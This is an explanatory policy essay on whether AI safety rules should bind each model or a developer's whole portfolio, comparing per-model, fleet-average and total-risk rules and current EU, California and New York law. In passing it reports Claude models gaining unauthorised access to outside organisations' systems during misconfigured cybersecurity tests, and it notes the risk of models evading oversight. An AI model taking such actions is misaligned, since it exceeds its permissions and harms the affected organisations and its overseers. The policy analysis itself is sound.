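# Should AI safety requirements bind each model or a developer's whole portfolio?

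## Models, developers and what a safety rule applies to

An AI safety law can require each model to meet its requirements by itself, or it can apply to the developer and cover everything the company trains, runs and sells. If the law applies to the developer, the regulator might assess the company's security practices, the total risk from all its models, or an average in which a safe model offsets a dangerous one. People use "portfolio-level regulation" for any of these, though a developer would respond to each differently.

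### From a training run to a range of models

A model is a trained AI system, identified by its weights. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that a computer combines with an input, such as a question or a file of code, to produce an output. A training program starts with more or less random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. Two copies with the same weights are the same model, even if the seller gives them different names or prices. The developer is the company, including its affiliates, that trains and controls the model.

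Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across text that includes much of the internet. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behavior with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to high-scoring outputs. When lawmakers first wrote rules around the size of training runs, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99 percent of the computing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent, and that many of them expected it to grow.

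Because of this split, one expensive pretraining run can lead to a family of models. A developer can post-train the same starting weights in several ways, or train them further months later and release the result under a higher version number. Smaller models need their own weights, but developers often train them on a larger model's outputs, so work on the larger model also benefits the smaller one. The performance gap between sizes can close quickly. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and o3-mini a few months later, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

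A developer can also keep the same weights and change the filters on requests, the tools the model can use, or the amount of computing it may spend on "thinking" before it answers. The same weights do better on many tasks with more thinking time.

### One developer's range

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is one developer with a portfolio of models. Its *Models overview* listed four current models for general customers in November 2026. A fifth product, Mythos, has restricted access.

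| Product | Who can use it | Price per million tokens, input / output | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that apply and qualify | $8 / $40 | Cybersecurity and biomedical research |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any customer | $8 / $40 | Demanding reasoning and long tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Any customer | $4 / $20 | Long-running coding and knowledge work |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Any customer | $2 / $10 | A balance of speed and intelligence |
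| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Any customer | From $0.10 / $0.50 | Fast, high-volume work such as sorting and extracting text |

Even counting a developer's models can be hard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the company's top two products, describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is available to anyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards. If weights identify a model, these two products are one model. A rule that "every model must pass" would then have to specify which product the developer should test, because the choice could easily decide the result.

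The price list has about twenty entries, going back to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with a note that older models might still be available. Customers can also combine models. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* recommends having a cheap model do the work and call a stronger one to check its plan. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser came within 10 percent of Fable 5's score at 63 percent of the price. A regulator who tested Sonnet 5 alone would have measured a weaker system than customers can build from the models on the list.

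In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies are now adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones. A law that begins to apply when a product goes on sale would not have covered those models when the researchers found the weaknesses. Developers can also make safety decisions before a model is fully trained. On 30 November, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back a model it had not finished training. For safety purposes, a developer's portfolio therefore means all the models it trains, uses internally or offers to others.

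### How developers and lawmakers gauge risk

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Laws use it because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, accepts those advantages but points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more sceptical. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. They also doubt that anyone can define training compute cleanly. A definition has to settle, for example, whether to include the computing that generated artificial training data,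 and whether a failed run that the developer had to restart counts twice. Different states could settle these questions differently, which would matter a great deal to a developer with a model just under the threshold.

Tests for dangerous capabilities try to measure the risk more directly, by checking whether a model could give real help with something like a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The results are seldom a clear pass or fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a trial in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained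 that it was unclear what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous capabilities or stop the model from doing harm on its own. For example, Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, emphasizes safeguards in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether anyone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards the developer installs and how it tests them.

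A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

System cards assess particular models, but they can also rely on other models' assessments or on separate reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its safety case on Fable 5. Anthropic had already rated Fable 5's alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) as very low, and it found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new alignment properties of concern. An error in the assessment of Fable 5 would therefore carry over into the case for Opus 5. Testing every model from scratch would avoid that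 but would repeat a lot of work. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to a separate company report from August, which attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Four choices in every safety rule

Anyone drafting an AI safety rule has to decide what triggers the rule, who bears the duty, what the regulator or developer assesses, and how to combine the results if there are several models. The rule's text may not separate these four questions.

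The trigger is the fact that brings a model or a developer under the law. It may be a property of a model, such as training compute, or of a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add the number of users as a possible measure. They consider such thresholds often imperfect but necessary, and want lawmakers to be able to change the cutoff and to replace the measure when it stops working.

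Safety rules mostly place duties on the developer or the businesses that use its models, and never on the model itself, which cannot file a report or pay a fine. A per-model rule, often described as one that "binds each model", therefore requires a company to make sure that every covered model meets a requirement on its own.

Most of the confusion is about what to assess, which could be the bare weights, the weights with their safeguards, the whole set of models, or the way the company works. Some hazards don't belong to any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of how a company handles secret new algorithms and how it watches for insiders who might sabotage critical safety systems. A rule against such hazards places a duty on the whole developer and involves no averaging. If a rule applies to models, its drafter must also decide when an altered copy counts as a new model. California's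 SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a further-trained copy of a covered model as covered in its own right only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

How a law combines results matters only when there are several. The law may require each model to pass separately, or it may use the average or total of the results. This choice is independent of the other three. A statute can place every duty on the company and still require it to show that each of its models passes, without letting good results offset bad ones.

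A rule's trigger can also depend on a single model while its duty falls on the company. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which his successor rescinded, applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department set its own definition. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes, the duty to report fell on companies, including those that had only shown an intent to develop such a model. A legislature could keep that trigger and attach a wider duty, such as securing the weights of every model the company holds. One large training run would then bring the company's small, old and internal models under the rule, even if none came near the threshold.

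### The comparison with cars

A fleet average is a requirement that the weighted average of a firm's products has to meet, so a good product can offset a bad one. If a carmaker sells equal numbers of two cars, one that burns 10 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres and one that burns 4, its average is 7. The firm meets a standard of 7 litres even though the less efficient car would fail on its own. The United States has regulated carmakers this way since the late 1970s under its Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme, which also lets firms earn credits for beating the standard. CAFE is the natural comparison for AI because a small number of large AI firms also sell ranges of products that differ in power and price, and because carmakers have had almost fifty years to find ways of meeting the average that its designers did not intend. AI developers under a similar rule could be expected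 to look for similar ways. Fuel is easier to average than AI risk, however, because a litre saved in one car makes up for a litre burned in another, while a harmless model does not obviously make up for one that could help someone build a weapon.

Choosing between the model and the portfolio means deciding which parts of a safety requirement each model should have to meet on its own, which should apply to the developer as a whole, and whether a regulator should ever let a developer offset one model's risk with another's safety. The answers depend partly on how the risks from different models add up, and partly on how developers would change their products once a rule counted them together.

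## Four ways to apply one standard to several models

Suppose a legislature has decided how much catastrophic risk from AI it will accept and wants to write that limit into law. A company with several models may pass or fail depending on whether the limit applies to each model's risk, their average risk or their total risk.

Let pᵢ be the probability that a developer's model number i causes at least one severe harm in a given year. One definition of "severe" comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The probability has to cover every way people can access the model. If a developer sells the same weights with strict safeguards and with looser ones, pᵢ includes the risk from both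 products.

Let wᵢ be model i's share of the developer's total use, for example its share of all the tokens the developer's models process in a year. L is the limit for a single model or for an average, and B is a risk budget for the whole portfolio.

### The four rules

A per-model rule requires pᵢ ≤ L for every model i. A developer with nine models within the limit and one over it fails until it fixes or withdraws that one.

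A fleet average requires w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ ≤ L. The left side is an ordinary weighted average, whereas US fuel-economy law uses a harmonic one.

A total-risk limit sets a cap, B, on the probability that at least one of the models causes a severe harm during the year. If model i has probability pᵢ of causing one, it has probability 1 − pᵢ of causing none. If the models' failures are independent, multiplying these second probabilities gives the probability that no model causes a severe harm, so the rule requires 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ B. When the pᵢ are small, the left side is close to their sum. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the probability that an attacker gets into a network by phishing or through a software flaw.

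A developer-wide duty, which has no such formula, might require the company to protect the weights of all its models from theft or to publish a regular report on its risks. Good security should lower several of the pᵢ at once, but the duty sets no maximum for any of them.

The average is never higher than the largest pᵢ, and the largest pᵢ is never higher than the total. If a legislature set the same limit for all three, the fleet average would therefore be the most lenient rule and the total-risk limit the strictest. But the legislature would probably set the total-risk limit, B, higher than the per-model limit, L, because otherwise a developer with one model at L would have no room for a second. A developer could then pass the per-model rule and fail the total-risk limit, or the reverse.

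### Two invented developers

In this example, L is 0.5 percent and B is 2 percent. Developer A has three models with yearly risks of 1, 0.2 and 0.05 percent, and their shares of use are 10, 30 and 60 percent. Developer B has ten equally used models, each with a yearly risk of 0.4 percent. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A's average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.19 percent. Its total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.998 × 0.9995, or about 1.25 percent. Each of B's models is at 0.4 percent, so B's average is also 0.4 percent. Its total is 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 3.9 percent.

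| Rule | Requirement | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-model rule | Every model at most 0.5% | Fails (highest is 1%) | Passes (all at 0.4%) |
| Fleet average | Weighted average at most 0.5% | Passes (0.19%) | Passes (0.4%) |
| Total-risk limit | Chance of any severe harm at most 2% | Passes (about 1.25%) | Fails (about 3.9%) |
| Developer-wide duty | No limit on probability | Depends on how the company works | Depends on how the company works |

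B is about three times as likely as A to cause a catastrophe in a given year, but a regulator with only a per-model rule would penalise A and not B. A regulator using only the fleet average would penalise neither.

The two companies would also have to do different things to comply. A's riskiest model accounts for four-fifths of its total risk. If A halved that model's risk, it would pass every numerical rule in the table. B has no outlier, so to get under 2 percent it would have to withdraw five of its models or halve the risk of all ten.

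A per-model limit can cap total risk only if the law also limits the number of models. Four independent models at exactly 0.5 percent have a total risk just under 2 percent, and a fifth raises it to about 2.5 percent. A limit on each company's total risk has a similar gap, because it doesn't limit the number of companies. If ten separate companies each owned one of B's models, every company would pass with 0.4 percent, and the public would face the same 3.9 percent.

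### Lowering the average without lowering the risk

If A doubles the use of its safest model, perhaps by cutting the price, while use of the other two stays the same, the shares become 6.25, 18.75 and 75 percent. The average falls from 0.19 to about 0.14 percent. But the model with the 1 percent risk hasn't changed, the same people can use it for the same things, and the total is still 1.25 percent.

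In practice, the extra use might make the safest model somewhat more likely to cause harm. Suppose its risk doubles along with its use, to 0.1 percent. A's total risk then rises to about 1.3 percent, but its average still falls, to 0.175 percent, so the regulator would record an improvement even though the company had become more dangerous.

If a developer's average risk is weighted by use, enough use of a low-risk model can offset almost any risk from another model. Suppose 99 percent of use went to a model with a 0.05 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The remaining 1 percent could go to a model with a 45 percent chance, and the developer would still meet a 0.5 percent limit on the average. A model that only a few vetted customers can use would have very little weight, and an internal model would have none if the law counted only customers' use.

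The problem is weighting a yearly probability by use. A car's fuel consumption is a rate per kilometre, so the fleet's average rate multiplied by the total distance driven gives the fuel burned. A drafter could similarly estimate an AI model's risk per million requests. The average would then have a clear meaning, although the total risk could still grow with use. But some of the worst risks don't depend on how much a model is used. A thief who steals a model's weights can do as much damage with a model that had a thousand customers as with one that had a million. Any rule that lets a safe product offset a dangerous one, if that is ever legitimate, needs to weight them by something better than share of use.

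The total-risk limit does not have this problem, because adding a safe model never lowers the total. A developer over the limit has to make an existing model safer or withdraw it.

### When models fail together

The formula for total risk assumes that models fail independently of each other. That is a poor assumption for models from one company, which often share training data, safeguards, testing contractors and staff.

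Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Because the mistake was in the test setup, it could affect any model that went through those tests.

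A shared safeguard can fail in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A gap like that affects every model the contractors use.

If a regulator knows each pᵢ but not how the failures are related, the total could be anywhere from the largest pᵢ to the sum of all the pᵢ. For B, the range is 0.4 to 4 percent. At the low end, the ten models fail only in the same year, once in 250 years on average, and B would comfortably pass the 2 percent limit.

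A middle case is more realistic. Suppose half of each model's 0.4 percent risk comes from a shared cause that makes all ten fail, and the rest is independent. B's total drops from 3.9 to about 2.2 percent, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year rises from around one in 10²⁴ under independence to one in 500.

So a limit on the chance of "at least one" severe harm rewards a developer whose models all share the same flaw. The average number of models that fail per year is 0.04 in every version of the example. If ten failures do ten times the damage of one, the expected harm is also the same in every version. If simultaneous failures overwhelm the people who have to respond, the expected harm is higher when models share a flaw. A drafter who wants to avoid this should limit expected harm or add a separate limit on several models failing at once. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations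 for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes "simultaneous failures of frontier models" in its definition of intolerable risk.

With deliberate misuse, the common cause is often the attacker. If B's ten models are about equally useful to someone planning an attack, the tenth adds little risk, because anyone who would use it already has nine others. Adding up ten separate risks would then count the same attacker ten times, and B's true total might be close to 0.4 percent. With accidents, each new model in a new setting is another chance for something to go wrong. A total-risk limit would have to treat misuse and accidents differently, and also account for risks that arise only when models work together.

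Shared causes also affect the estimates. If a company's tests miss a kind of failure, every pᵢ is too low, and no way of combining them will correct the error.

### How well anyone can estimate the probabilities

Developers' safety frameworks mostly don't contain values of pᵢ. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that they set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one large developer 0 percent on whether its framework states its risk tolerance as a numerical probability times a numerical severity.

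Developers describe risk in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, calls one kind of harm "very unlikely" and another "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Its misalignment section focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2, and covers the others in about a page. A regulator could not tell from the report's overall misalignment rating of "low" whether Anthropic was above or below a limit of 0.5 percent.

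Even a standard's wording is open to dispute. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR assessed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

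Cybercrime is the easiest area to quantify because there are records of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm a successful attack causes. They calculate this with and without AI and take the difference. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, they estimate that unrestricted commercial access would add about $68 billion of harm a year.

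That figure is much less certain than it looks. It scales with an estimate of the world's total cybercrime damage, which has a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of the other inputs are the authors' provisional guesses, and they leave out any benefit from defenders using AI. They defend only one result across the whole interval, which is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year.

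It also isn't a pᵢ, because nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, spread over many incidents, each far too small to count as a catastrophe. To fill in the formulas, someone would have to estimate the chance of a single attack that did over $1 billion of damage, which is much harder.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of different kinds of attack. Nine human experts gave estimates for one of them, and the researchers also used language models to simulate experts, which let them cover the other eight. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as how many more attackers there would be. Murray and colleagues estimated that current AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against using the exact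 numbers for decisions yet.

In biology, researchers have estimated yearly probabilities that look much more like pᵢ. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 already could. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly probability of a narrower event, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, from 0.15 to 1 percent.

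These numbers are close to the limits in the invented example, but they cover every AI developer in the world. Nobody has shown how to divide the increase among particular models, and developers don't control all of it. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts estimated the risk at 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent with safeguards that included a legal requirement for companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

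There is also no record to check such forecasts against. Anterola and colleagues decline to give any figure for biological risk because sophisticated biological attacks have essentially never happened in modern times. Researchers can test forecasts of some of the steps, though. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the results of a randomised trial of language models as laboratory help. The generalist forecasters did better than the biologists. After both groups had seen the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved closer together, although this doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

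Anterola and colleagues think nobody can yet model how AI that automates AI research could lead to harm. They propose a threshold based on speed instead, which a model would cross if it caused AI to progress at least five times faster than its trend for three months or more.

All these estimates also leave out events nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers this the central limitation of current risk analysis, because analysts can't assign a probability to an event they haven't listed. Raman and colleagues expect estimates for new kinds of catastrophe to give a very broad range rather than a clear threshold, and they recommend generous safety margins.

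### Which rules work without the numbers

In the invented example, suppose the true risks could be anywhere from about a third of the estimates to about three times as high, a tenfold range like the one for cybercrime damage. Suppose also that all of a developer's estimates are wrong in the same direction. A's riskiest model then has a risk of between 0.3 and 3 percent, its average is between 0.06 and 0.6 percent, and its total is between 0.4 and 3.9 percent. Each of B's models has a risk of between 0.13 and 1.3 percent, and B's total is between 1.3 and 12 percent. Each range includes the limit that applies, so all six numerical results in the table could be wrong.

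A fleet average requires numbers that a regulator can multiply and add, so it cannot be applied to ratings such as "low" and "very low". Test scores are not an adequate substitute. Anterola and colleagues cite a simulated attack on a company network in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview did so in six. Averaging those results with the zeros of a dozen weaker models would produce a number that did not measure the risk of any one model or of the portfolio.

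The total-risk limit fails for the same reason, although a crude version might work. A regulator could limit how many models above some capability level a company may offer, or require the company to argue in writing that the combined risk of its models is acceptable. Outsiders could at least criticise the argument, as METR did with Anthropic's.

A per-model rule still works if it uses a test instead of a probability, because the regulator then only has to know which side of a line a model is on. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. No model did this before 2026, and the proposal doesn't depend on their dollar estimates being right. But Murray and colleagues' general objection to capability thresholds applies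 here too, because nobody would know how much risk the safeguards remove or whether they remove enough. A company like B could also keep adding models just below the line.

Only the developer-wide duty stays the same, because it never depended on a probability. An inspector can check who has access to the weights, or whether the filters run on every channel, including the contractor channel that Anthropic missed for eleven months. Testing a model's weights would not have revealed that gap. But A and B could both pass such an inspection while their risks remained at 1.25 and 3.9 percent.

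## What current AI laws and company policies bind

No AI law in force in December 2026 regulates developers by the average risk of their models or sets a numerical limit on their total risk. The laws combine per-model rules, which mostly apply at release, with developer-wide duties on security, governance and reporting. Large developers' own safety frameworks are largely similar. The main differences are in how far one model's assessment can count towards another's and whether models that are never released outside the company must be reviewed.

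### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) and heavier duties for those with "systemic risk". Whether the heavier duties apply depends on the individual model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's executive order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has many business users.

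The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The provider must meet them separately for each model with systemic risk. It must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. The duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

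Under a rule like this, the definition of one model matters a lot. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines define a model's lifecycle as starting with a large pretraining run and including whatever the same developer later does to the model. Several post-trained versions of the same starting weights therefore count as one model under the guidelines, though they would count as several under a definition based on weights. A different company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

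The Act is less clear about internal models. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text) exempts a developer's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer and the Commission could easily disagree about a model that only does research inside the company.

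The Act doesn't spell out how to assess systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The Code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

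A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice writes one safety framework for the whole company and a separate report for each model. The framework sets out the company's risk tiers and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The model report applies that method to one model, and the company sends it to the EU's AI Office before release. The company may go ahead with the model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. Some commitments apply to the company itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must assign responsibility for oversight, protect whistleblowers, keep safety records for at least ten years, and report some incidents within two days.

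Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, points out that signatories to the Code can't assess a model in isolation. They have to consider new architectures, forecasts of how much computing power will be available, and what experts and the public think about AI's effects. This broadens the assessment of each model's risk, but the Code doesn't require companies to add up the risks of all their models.

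### How the EU Code lets one model's evidence serve another

Under the Code, signatories can do less work to test closely related models by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have completed the full risk process with an acceptable result, and the signatory must have reported on it to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about how the reference model was built and what safeguards it has. The Code treats this condition as met if the signatory developed the model. There must also be no other good reason to doubt that the reference model's risks are acceptable.

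The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets several conditions. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks. And the signatory must know of no change in the model's design, behavior, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. The signatory compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model could qualify as similarly safe on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

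A model that qualifies as similarly safe faces fewer requirements, most importantly for outside testing. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory doesn't need independent evaluators if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that has already complied, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework and model report for a similarly safe model. It can also skip the six-monthly update that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models.

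Two further provisions work in a similar way. A signatory may file one report for several models if nobody could understand the assessment of one without the others. Claude Opus 5 seems to qualify, since its safety case relies on Fable 5's. The second provision exempts a model from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than some model, even a competitor's, whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

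An error in the reference model's assessment would carry over to models that rely on it, as it would from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and the Code only partly guards against this. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another reference for the models that depended on it or do the work it had skipped. Those models can stay on sale during the six months, which is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

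The benchmark condition also protects less than it seems to, because it compares capability, and a model can be no more capable than its predecessor but more willing to act against instructions. The Code requires signatories to consider known differences in a model's tendencies, but this doesn't cover differences nobody has tested for, and the exemption removes the outside evaluator who might have found them.

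### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature passed its predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

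SB 53 has two triggers, one for models and one for companies. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any further training by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains such a model or starts to. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates together also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

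One duty applies to releases. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, so a release limited to vetted customers still counts. The report must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), companies that already put this information in a system card meet this requirement.

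The other duties attach to the company:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a yearly review |
| Send the state a summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
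| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers, with an anonymous reporting channel at large ones | Continuously |

According to the California legislature's analysis, the safety framework applies only to a company's frontier models, although Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes it as "enterprise-wide" and says it must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use. The framework does not cover a small model whose own training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if the developer trained it on a larger model's outputs. There has already been a dispute over whether a particular release was covered.

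SB 53 goes further than the EU Act on internal use because its duties start when training starts, rather than when a model is sold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of models. The law specifically mentions the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The quarterly summary gives California's Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, some idea of what the company found.

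SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but requires it to publish them in a framework and follow them, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no safety standard that a model could fail, so a developer with an undemanding framework could comply in full. A developer that included a total-risk limit in its framework would have to respect it, but the law doesn't require one. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from the development, storage, use or deployment of "a frontier model", in the singular, so a developer can assess its models separately and never combine the results.

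### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law closely tracks California's SB 53. The original version defined a frontier model using two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version follows California's law on which models it covers.

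The answers to the four questions are therefore nearly the same for New York as for California. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Its law charges large developers a fee to fund oversight but has no whistleblower protections. MultiState reports that negotiators also dropped the requirement for an outside audit.

The bigger difference may be the regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department supervises banks and insurers, and is used to examining whole institutions as well as their products. It could ask developers for information that California doesn't collect, but whether it could demand an assessment of combined risk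 would depend on the scope of its rulemaking power.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and in other countries. If that consensus holds, state laws will typically require a framework for the company and a report for each major release.

### The federal bills

Three bills pending in Congress would go further: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

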